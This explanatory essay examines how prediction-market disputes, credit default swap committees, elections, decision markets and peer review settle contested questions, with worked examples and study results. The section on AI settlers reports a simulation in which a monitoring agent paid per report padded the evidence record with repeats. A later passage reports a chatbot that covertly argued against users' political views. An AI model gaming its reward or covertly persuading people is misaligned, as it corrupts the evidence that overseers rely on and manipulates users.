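Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* reports that Polymarket stated on 1 July, before the last vote, that "a consensus of credible reporting has not confirmed" that Zelenskyy had worn a suit. The contract closed at "No" on 8 July. Trading volume was about $14 million when DL News first covered the dispute and $242 million by the end.

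The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* states that the market had "originally resolved" to "Yes" on 1 July and that UMA then reversed it. But "Yes" never won more than 8% of a vote, so UMA probably overturned a proposed answer rather than a final ruling.

Many traders believed that large token holders had rigged the result. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* found that fewer than ten holders supplied nearly all of the roughly 18 million tokens in the vote, and that three accounts supplied over 70%. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. So few voters could have colluded, but collusion isn't needed to explain the result, since the ruling in May and Polymarket's own statement both pointed to "No", and anyone who voted otherwise risked a penalty.

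"Yes" never traded above 20 cents in the final days. Traders were estimating the chance that UMA's voters would say Zelensky had worn a suit, not the chance that he had worn one.

The same problems returned in 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* found in May that about one dispute in five had at least one voter with money on the answer, according to The Defiant. In June a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Another dispute concerned the company Strategy's sale of bitcoin. Polymarket added a note on 1 June, too late for anyone who had bought the contract in May to have read it first, saying that confirmation outside the contract's time frame did not count. UMA's voters upheld "No" (The Block, *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome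 on Strategy bitcoin sale market*).

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but allowing an appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of voters who were wrong. A vote would go ahead only if the stake needed to control it was worth at least as much as a cheat could gain. In a simulation on past Polymarket data, rewards of $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99% of the markets that met this condition. The design would still need an external arbiter, though less often.

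### How committees settle credit default swaps

Banks and investment funds faced the settlement problem before Polymarket existed. In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. Large sums can depend on what counts as a default. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that industry committees decide this. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, set them up in 2009. A full committee has fifteen voting members, ten from dealer banks and five from investment firms, and at least twelve must agree. If they don't, the question can go to three outside reviewers.

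Greece tested the system in March 2012. On 1 March the committee ruled unanimously that no default event had yet occurred. Greece then used new legal clauses to force reluctant bondholders into an exchange that wrote off much of its debt, and on 9 March the committee ruled unanimously that this was a default event. An auction valued the bonds at 21.5% of their face value, so sellers of swaps owed the other 78.5%.

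Committee members often trade the swaps they rule on, much as UMA's voters may hold Polymarket contracts. But the committee members are named firms that publish their votes and must deal with each other again, so they have more reputation to lose than anonymous token holders. The outside reviewers also provide a check that UMA lacks.

A correct ruling can still reward bad behaviour. In 2013 the Spanish gambling company Codere paid interest two days late because a Blackstone fund, which held swaps on Codere's debt, had made the delay a condition of a loan. The late payment met the definition of a default, so the fund collected on its swaps. The industry narrowed the definition in 2019, after a similar plan involving an American housebuilder.

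### AI systems as settlers

An AI system could read the rules and the evidence faster than a committee, and it need not hold any contracts. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five language models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and told them to search only for information from before UMA's ruling. The best model agreed with UMA on 89.58% of them. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since a model that correctly answered "No" on the minerals deal would have been marked wrong.

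The same study tested whether models could predict from a contract's wording that it would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from confused events and conflicting reports. If so, better drafting would prevent only some of them.

Kota used Kalshi's rulings as the answer key and tested three small or older models on 1,189 questions. The best model alone got 82.42% right, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence got 83.43%. Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When they debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that others gave confidently. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time. Kota suggests settling those automatically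 and sending the rest to people. Today's best models would probably score higher, but their remaining errors would still matter, because traders can look for the questions the models get wrong and bet on them.

Rewards can also corrupt an AI settler's evidence. Chen, Peng and colleagues simulated markets in which a monitoring agent supplied evidence for settling up to 60 contracts. When the agent was paid for new evidence, an average of 0.80 contracts were settled wrongly. The average rose to 2.22 when it was paid for each report, which led it to fill the record with repeats. Paying per report made the number of reports a poor proxy for useful evidence.

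### Markets that choose policies

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and prediction markets would choose the policies expected to raise it. Each proposal would have two markets. In one, traders would bet on what welfare will be if the government adopts the policy, and in the other, on what it will be if the government does not. The government would adopt the policy if the price in the first market was higher, and trades in the market whose condition was not met would be cancelled. Markets used in this way are called decision markets.

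The two prices can favour a harmful policy even if every trader is right. Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, and the two are equally likely. A policy lowers welfare by 5 in either case, but the government adopts it in 80% of good times and only 20% of bad times, perhaps because it can afford to. Adoption is then a sign of good times:

| | Chance of good times | Expected welfare |
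|---|---|---|
| Policy adopted | 80% | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = **87** |
| Policy not adopted | 20% | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = **68** |

The price conditional on adoption is 19 points higher than the price conditional on non-adoption. The policy itself lowers the outcome by 5 points, but governments adopt it at times when the outcome would be 24 points higher anyway. Each price is a correct forecast, but the difference between them does not measure the policy's effect.

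Traders can also profit by forcing a worse choice. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved this in 2010 for markets in which the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Suppose the city must choose between two flood barriers. Barrier B has a 70% chance of working and trades at 70 cents. Barrier A has a 65% chance but trades at only 40 cents, and one trader knows that is too low. If the trader buys until A reaches 65 cents, the city picks B and cancels every trade on A, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader pushes A to 71 cents, the city picks A. If the price rose steadily, the trader paid an average of about 55.5 cents for contracts worth 65 cents on average. Anyone who pushes A back below B earns nothing on A, because those trades are cancelled too.

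Random choice removes both problems. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Michael Ruberry and Victor Shnayder showed in 2011 that traders have reason to be honest if every option has some chance of selection and payments rise as that chance falls. If the city picks the barrier with the lower price 5% of the time, bets on that barrier must pay 20 times as much when it does. A trader then earns the same on average from a correct forecast, whichever barrier is ahead. In the welfare example, a coin toss is equally likely to adopt the policy in good times and in bad. Contracts that count only when the coin decides would trade at 75 with adoption and 80 without, and the difference is the policy's harm of 5.

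This honesty requires the government to sometimes take the option it thinks is worse. The less often it does so, the larger the payments it must promise. Officials might choose the design of a form at random, but they would be unlikely to decide that way whether to evacuate a city.

Hanson replies that the first problem arises only if the decision depends on something the prices don't reflect. In the welfare example, traders who knew that times were good would put welfare at 95 with the policy and 100 without it, so the prices would favor rejecting the policy. He would therefore let officials trade on what they know and have a fixed rule determine the decision as soon as the prices are available. This is a good answer where such a rule is followed, but a weaker one where ministers make the final decision and know things they cannot reveal.

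Hanson argues that people who push prices the wrong way attract better-informed traders, who can profit by trading against them. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, he, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate. But that experiment used an ordinary market, where traders are paid for correcting a price. In Othman and Sandholm's case, the cancelled trades remove that reward.

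### Which questions fit in a contract

Under futarchy, somebody also has to settle the contracts by measuring welfare years later, while traders and governments watch how it is done. If the measure is national income, the markets will favour policies that raise it, including some that make people worse off.

A question works well as a contract if a named source will publish the answer by a fixed date and the contract allows for every possible answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket could mark only one outcome as true when the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship ended with two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. Traders must also be unable to do what the Blackstone fund did and profit by causing the event. And they must expect to collect reasonably soon. At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in thirty years is worth 23 cents today, so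 few people will spend much on research to correct its price.

Some harms are too large for any payment to matter. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that the people an AI agent affects should pledge a special currency for or against its operation. The pledges would determine how much computing power the agent gets. They limit the scheme to agents whose harms are reversible and whose results someone can confirm. They consider a market inappropriate for catastrophic harm, and rely instead on a safety limit that no amount of support can raise.

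The city on the tidal river could easily write a contract on whether the gauge at its main bridge will pass four metres before 2030. It could write another on whether water will come over the walls, though years without a flood would provide little evidence of whether the price was right. Neither contract would show whether the walls are good enough. The council could write a third contract on that question and settle it by referendum, but traders would then be forecasting how residents will vote rather than whether the walls will hold.

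## What does an election verify?

An election settles who governs on a date fixed in advance, and anyone can check the result by counting the votes. If the city on the tidal river votes for a mayor in May, it will have one soon afterwards, however much its residents disagree about the walls. The result stands even if the choice was a mistake, as a ruling by a court of last resort does. But the election doesn't show whether the last mayor's policies worked.

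Outsiders can check the count itself very well. Suppose voting machines show one candidate ahead by 10% of all ballots. A misread ballot changes the margin by at most two votes, so if that candidate actually lost, at least 5% of the machines' records must differ from the paper ballots. Officials draw 60 paper ballots at random and compare each with its record. If the announced winner actually lost, the chance that all 60 match is at most 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. With the same percentage margin, a country needs hardly more ballots in its sample than a town does. If some ballots don't match, officials draw more and, if doubts remain, count all of them by hand. The statistician Philip Stark proposed audits of this kind in 2008, and Colorado ran the first statewide ones in 2017.

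### Removing rulers without bloodshed

The philosopher Karl Popper thought most theorists of democracy expect too much of elections. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay for *Der Spiegel* in 1987, he divided states into those where people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those where they can't. He considered "Who should rule?" the wrong question. Any government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, whoever leads it.

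This defence does not require voters to choose well. Popper, quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*, denied that democratic institutions guarantee "right or wise" policies. Contentment is also only a proxy for good government, since people can be content behind a wall that is about to fail.

Popper wanted an election to give a clear judgement on the government, so he criticised proportional representation, under which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. Suppose a governing party falls from 52% of the seats to 44%. It loses its majority but can stay in office by forming a coalition with a small party that has 7%. Voters also can't easily tell which member of a coalition to blame. Popper preferred two large parties, because a heavy defeat then forces the loser to change. There is some evidence for his point about blame.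 In a 1993 study of 19 democracies, Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten found that the economy affected governments' votes more where responsibility for policy was clear.

The argument depends on the winner allowing the next election. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* points out that Popper's definition is no help when leaders who believe in democracy hand over office to successors who do not.

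### How the threat of dismissal works

Popper did not explain how large the incentive is. Economists later built models of retrospective voting, in which people vote for or against an incumbent based on past results. In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) imagined an officeholder who profits from public spending, for example through favours from overpaid contractors, and so wants to spend more than the public does. Voters respond by setting a limit and re-electing only officeholders who stay within it.

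Barro concluded that this control is only partly effective. If the limit is too strict, the officeholder gains more by taking the money now and losing the next election. How much voters can demand depends on the salary, the time between elections and the opportunities for profit. An officeholder who can't run again has no next election to lose, so voters should refuse to grant a last term. But then the term before it becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies.

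Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, suggested that parties solve this problem because they outlast their leaders and can discipline them. His model adds a more realistic difficulty, that voters see results but not effort. In the model, performance is effort multiplied by luck. The incumbent learns how lucky the term will be and then decides how hard to work. Voters see only performance and re-elect any incumbent whose performance reaches a threshold K.

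Suppose re-election is worth 10 units of effort to the mayor, and luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Reaching K takes K ÷ luck units of effort, so the mayor tries only if luck is at least K/10. Average performance is then K × (1 − K/10):

| Threshold K | Chance that the mayor tries | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 1, the mayor nearly always wins and does little. A threshold of 9 is so hard to reach that the mayor usually gives up. The best threshold is 5, although the mayor then loses office half the time. When luck is 0.4, for example, reaching it would take 12.5 units of effort, more than the office is worth, so the mayor does nothing.

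Ferejohn thought voters should keep the same threshold in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in his proof. The value of re-election depends on how strict voters will be later, so it is not a constant 10. If voters promise to be lenient in future, the office is worth more and the incumbent works harder now. Under the same assumptions about luck and effort, the best threshold falls from one term to the next, and the chance of dismissal falls with it, from 50% to about 32%. Equal performances in different terms can therefore deserve different verdicts. The threshold is meant to make politicians work, and reaching it does not mean that the city has been governed well enough.

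All politicians in Ferejohn's model are equally able, so voters know that replacing one will not get them a better one. They also lose nothing by carrying out a threat to dismiss a politician.

Voters' control weakens further when they want different things. Suppose the city has three districts and a mayor needs the support of two. Each district demands £3 million of new works for its votes. The mayor funds two of them and ignores the third, which then offers its votes for £2 million. One of the others has to lower its demand, and eventually the mayor can win for almost nothing. Ferejohn showed that voters can avoid this if they all judge the mayor by one measure for the whole city, such as total flood damage. But they must first agree on the measure, which is then subject to Goodhart's law.

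### How much can voters learn from a good term?

Because politicians differ, voters can use an election to select good people as well as to punish poor performance. James Fearon's 1999 chapter, *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasts these two purposes, which can conflict. For example, voters may want the threat of dismissal to make a talented but lazy mayor work harder. By election day, however, the term is over, and the mayor may still be better than the challenger. If so, voters who look ahead will re-elect the mayor, who can foresee this and ignore the threat.

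Selection requires voters to infer ability from results, and results are noisy. Suppose good and bad incumbents are equally common, and a good one has a successful term 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an incumbent with n successful terms in a row is good is

0.6^n ÷ (0.6^n + 0.4^n).

| Successful terms in a row | Chance that the incumbent is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
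| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 8 | 96% |

To be 95% sure that an incumbent is good, voters would need to see eight successful four-year terms in a row, which would take 32 years. They can vote sensibly with less certainty. An untried challenger has a 50% chance of being good, so an incumbent who has succeeded once is the better choice. But if voters re-elect incumbents who succeed and replace those who fail, 40% of bad incumbents win a second term and 40% of good ones lose their jobs.

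Bad incumbents can also imitate good ones. If fear of dismissal makes every bad incumbent work as hard as a good one in the first term, both types succeed 60% of the time, and a success leaves the probability that the incumbent is good at 50%. Voters get better government during that term but learn nothing about which incumbents to keep.

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, estimated the size of these effects for American governors. They fitted a model to data from states that allow two terms, then calculated what would happen if governors could serve only one. They estimated that 52% of governors were good, meaning that they work hard whether or not they can be re-elected. The chance of a second term led 27% of the bad ones to work hard in their first, which raised the share of hard-working first-term governors by 13 percentage points. Voters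 were 4.2% better off than under a one-term limit, and about two-thirds of the gain came from discipline rather than selection. Because the model measures performance by governors' approval ratings, it can show that elections make governors do more of what voters approve of, but not whether voters approve of the right things.

Theory does not guarantee even this much. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) found that good long-run results are always possible when voters can replace politicians who perform badly. But even where conditions favour discipline, shirking never ends in some of the model's possible outcomes.

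A dry term is hardly any evidence that the flood walls are sound. Weak walls that fail in a flood with a 1% chance each year will still hold through a four-year term 96% of the time. If a good mayor's walls never fail, a dry term raises the probability that the mayor is good from 50% to only 51%. A flood would expose the bad mayor at once, but it will probably come long after that mayor has left office.

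### Prevention, relief and sharks

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters reward prevention. It compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in America's 3,141 counties with federal spending on disasters in each county, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national trends and how each county had voted before.

Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, such as flood protection. When a county's relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. A dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all. By this estimate, spending another $1 per person on preparedness would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion, though the gain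 may be smaller if governments do the most urgent projects first. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Difficulty in assigning credit can't be the whole reason voters ignored preparedness projects, because they ignored even those that a president began and finished within one term. Project size doesn't explain it either, since large projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and money for clearing a town's debris had no detectable effect.

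These are correlations in past data, and governments do not hand out relief at random. Healy and Malhotra found that counties that had voted for the president's party received more relief. Other researchers think voters are less short-sighted than the election results suggest. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, rather than because they have never lived through a disaster (WashU's *Preparation versus relief*, 2021). According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, voters want preparedness more than legislators realise. Both findings concern the policies people say they support, but people who support a flood wall may not change their vote because of it.

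A disaster elsewhere can change that. In January 2005, experts called the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". The risk was the same in 2006, but California's voters had since seen levees fail in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, and 64% of them approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Even in Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not protect, 67% voted for it.

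Voters may also punish politicians for events that nobody could have prevented. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels made this argument using the shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. Tourists fled, leaving three-quarters of the rooms in the shore resorts empty. They estimate that President Woodrow Wilson's vote fell that November by about 3 percentage points in the four counties that depended on beach tourism.

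In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) examined all 97 fatal attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. The president's party lost an average of half a point in the county of the attack, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fowler and Hall also ran nearly 600 comparisons of coastal and inland counties in elections with no shark attacks. In 32% of these, the difference was as large as the one in New Jersey. Of the differences, 27% were statistically significant, whereas a reliable test would have produced about 5%.

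Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that most shark attacks, unlike those of 1916, do not ruin a region's economy or lead anyone to blame the president. This fairly answers the study of 97 attacks. Their reply to the comparisons without sharks is less convincing. They say that coastal and inland counties often diverge in their voting for familiar political reasons, and that Fowler and Hall name no such reason for New Jersey in 1916. But if gaps of this size are common, a single gap is weak evidence that sharks caused it, even if nobody knows what else did. *Beaches or Boarding?*, another study of the same election, was published in *American Politics Research* in February 2026.

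The wider claim does not depend on the shark attacks. Achen and Bartels also found that voters usually punished the party in power for droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, though the effect varied a good deal. Healy and Malhotra's estimates also suggest that the president's party loses votes after disaster damage, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Punishing a politician after a disaster can be rational. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argued that a disaster can reveal how well a government had prepared. Residents of the tidal city who vote out their mayor after a flood may be reacting to their first real evidence about the walls. They would be mistaken only if the walls were as good as anyone could reasonably have built.

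### Does better information change votes?

If voters choose badly because they know too little, telling them more should help. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan tested this in Brazil, where in 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. They compared towns whose audits were published before the October 2004 local elections with towns whose audits were published afterwards. Because a lottery set the order, the two groups should have been alike in other ways.

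A 2008 article on 373 towns found that auditors did the checking and voters acted on the results. Where auditors reported two cases of corruption, publishing the report before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. In towns with a local radio station, the drop was about 11 points, and honest mayors there gained from a clean report.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Metaketa I was a set of coordinated field trials in which researchers told voters about their politicians' performance shortly before an election. The teams agreed on their methods and published their plans in advance, so that nobody could report only the favourable results. They completed six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Thad Dunning and colleagues reported in 2019 that, on average, neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on support for incumbents.

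In the Brazilian trial, researchers gave out flyers showing whether auditors had approved the mayor's accounts. When a survey described an imaginary mayor with rejected accounts, people said they would vote against him. The flyers about their own mayor made no difference to how they voted.

The Brazilian audits and the Metaketa trials do not necessarily conflict. Unlike a leaflet, a radio station reaches a whole town at once, gives rival candidates something to campaign on and lets listeners know that their neighbours have heard the same news. The trials are therefore stronger evidence against leaflets and similar campaigns shortly before a vote than against a free press.

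Conversation with an AI system seems to move opinions much more. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. It matters whether people know the system is trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

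The small effect of covert persuasion is reassuring, at least for chatbots that people use mainly for other things. The larger figure comes from experiment participants, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Neither figure measures whether people's judgement improved. The covert chatbot argued against whatever view a person held, so it could move opinion away from the truth as easily as towards it.

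### Why votes do not add up to one public verdict

Even well-informed voters may have no collective opinion for an election to discover. Suppose the city can build a wall, restore the marsh or keep the money, and three equally large groups rank these options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Wall | Marsh | Keep the money |
| Riverside | Marsh | Keep the money | Wall |
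| Hill | Keep the money | Wall | Marsh |

Two groups out of three prefer the wall to the marsh, two prefer the marsh to keeping the money, and two prefer keeping the money to the wall. Every option loses to another one. If the council holds two votes in succession, whoever sets the order decides the outcome. To get the wall, the chair first holds a vote between the marsh and keeping the money. The marsh wins and then loses to the wall. Other orders would produce the other two results.

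The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever voting rule can remove the difficulty entirely. Arrow considered rules that take every voter's ranking of three or more options and produce a consistent ranking for the group, whatever the voters' rankings are. He set three further conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers the wall to the marsh, so does the group.
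- **Independence:** the group's choice between the wall and the marsh depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on what they think of keeping the money.
- **No dictator:** no single voter's ranking always prevails.

No rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options meets the three listed conditions, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A points system always gives a consistent ranking, but it violates independence because a change in how voters rank a third option can reverse the order of the other two.

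Different rules can choose different winners from the same ballots. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first preferences. The city's rule eliminated the weakest candidates one by one and transferred their votes, which made Bob Kiss mayor. The ballots showed that a third candidate, Andy Montroll, would have beaten either of them in a two-way race.

Election results depend on the voting rule and on who controls the agenda, and outsiders can't tell a sincere vote from a tactical one. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded that elections therefore can't reveal what the people want, and that they need only let voters get rid of rulers. This is close to Popper's position, though Riker reached it from mathematics.

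Riker's critics object that cycles are possible but uncommon. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical cases, including votes on slavery before the American Civil War, and argued that nearly all of the supposed cycles had not occurred. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review of 265 elections found cycles in about 9%. Cycles are rare partly because people often disagree along a single dimension. If residents want walls of three, four and six metres, and each prefers heights closer to their own favourite, then four metres beats both alternatives. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that preferences of this shape always produce such a winner in the middle.

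Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn raised a different objection in 1986: if results are arbitrary, then so is the removal of rulers, and a good government can lose as easily as a bad one. Riker had asked only that voters be able to reject a ruler, even if they had no coherent will. The possibility of removal is enough to make a tyrant's position unsafe, but if removal is arbitrary, it gives an ordinary mayor much less reason to govern well, because the incentive in Barro's and Ferejohn's models exists only if better performance makes re-election more likely.

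Most elections do not contain a hidden cycle, as the critics say, but this supports only the claim that a majority preferred the winner. With two candidates, Arrow's problem disappears and a simple majority works well, yet each voter still has only one vote for a whole bundle of policies. A mayor who wins 55% may have won because of the walls, in spite of them or without anyone thinking about them. Schneier on Security's *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* notes a common complaint that elections are "informationally poor" at combining preferences, and points to polls, public consultations and protests as sources of some of the missing information.

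### When is a majority likely to be right?

Condorcet also gave an argument for majority voting, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right, and they judge independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

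By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, for instance because of a common misconception about floods, the majority in an electorate of 101 is right about 2% of the time. In a larger electorate, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

Independence is also easily lost. If 10,001 residents all follow the advice of one engineer who is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time. The language models that voted on prediction-market questions had a milder form of this problem because they tended to make the same mistakes. Millions of voters who consult the same few AI systems could come to share those systems' errors, even if nobody intended to persuade them. Complete isolation would not be better, because voters who never hear an argument or read a survey may be right less than 50% of the time.

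The theorem can apply to the question of whether a four-metre wall would survive a particular flood, because that question has a correct answer, though engineers are more likely than most residents to know it. How much risk the city should accept, and how much it should pay to reduce that risk, depend partly on what residents value. A vote is a reasonable way to decide both, but there may be no independently correct answer to check the result against.

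## How well does peer review separate sound work from unsound?

The city on the tidal river will probably rely on engineers to judge its walls. Engineers, like other researchers, usually publish through peer review, in which specialists in the same field read a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. The decision is yes or no, but acceptance means only that a few readers found the work good enough.

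### From submission to decision

Suppose an engineer submits a paper arguing that walls like the city's can withstand a four-metre surge. A typical journal handles it in four steps:

1. **Screening.** An editor looks it over and may reject it at once, for instance because the subject doesn't suit the journal.
2. **Review.** The editor sends it to two or three specialists, who are usually unpaid and whose names the author doesn't learn.
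3. **Reports.** Each reviewer lists strengths and faults and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection.
4. **Decision.** The editor weighs the reports. Good news usually comes as a request for changes, and the reviewers may then read the paper again.

Computer science conferences do much the same on a fixed timetable. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, received 9,122 papers in 2021 and took four months to decide on them. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers took part, nearly every paper had at least three reviews, and authors had a week to respond. The conference accepted 25.6% of the papers.

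The engineer's reviewers would ask whether her model of the soil suits a tidal river and whether her conclusions follow from her figures. They would not normally rerun her analysis or inspect her raw data, and they would not drill for new soil samples. In one trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reviews took just under two hours on average, according to the 2016 meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. NeurIPS asks reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and those who choose 3 or less are stating that they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details.

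Reviewers take the data on trust, so they are poorly placed to catch fraud. *Peer Review* gives the example of Hwang Woo-suk, whose two fraudulent papers on stem cells passed review at *Science*.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge about a tenth of the submissions. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment without telling the committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

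These results can be compared with the disagreement expected if two committees decided at random. If each accepts a share p of the papers, the chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the papers. In 2021, p was 0.227, which gives 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
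| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| **Committees disagreed** | **43 (25.9%)** | **203 (23.0%)** |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| **Disagreement if random** | **38.7%** | **35.1%** |

The committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have if they had chosen papers at random. The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement, because it counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, compared with 38.7% for random choice.

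Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. A committee choosing at random would have rejected 77.3% of them. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. Acceptance therefore only weakly predicts what other experts would think. Selection for a special presentation is an even weaker predictor, since the committees picked 29 and 25 papers and agreed on only three.

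Some of this disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers what had happened, and in 48% of responses the reviewer called the paper borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

If each paper has a correct verdict, one of the two committees must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate in 2021 was at least 11.5%. The true rate could be much higher, because committees that agree can both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly.

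They also estimated how much of a reviewer's score was personal opinion. They split each score into three parts: the quality that all the paper's reviewers perceived, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's individual view of that paper. After they removed leniency, the other two parts had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers did not share.

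Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the papers had been cited. Review scores had no detectable correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but detectable one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. Part of this difference may be statistical, because nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to see. Citations are also only a proxy for quality, though one rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

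Journals do no better. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. One of their measures, Cohen's kappa, compares actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ chance disagreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average for pairs of reviewers was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend half of all papers, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5% of papers, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The NeurIPS committees had a higher kappa in 2021, about 0.34, partly because each committee pooled several opinions.

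The journal figures may overstate how much reviewers agree. Studies that covered more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published only when they found high agreement. Reviewers in the natural sciences agreed no more than those in the social sciences.

### Planted errors

Researchers can test whether reviewers find mistakes by adding some to a paper. In a trial that *JAMA* published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number they found.

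Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training during the study, but it helped only slightly.

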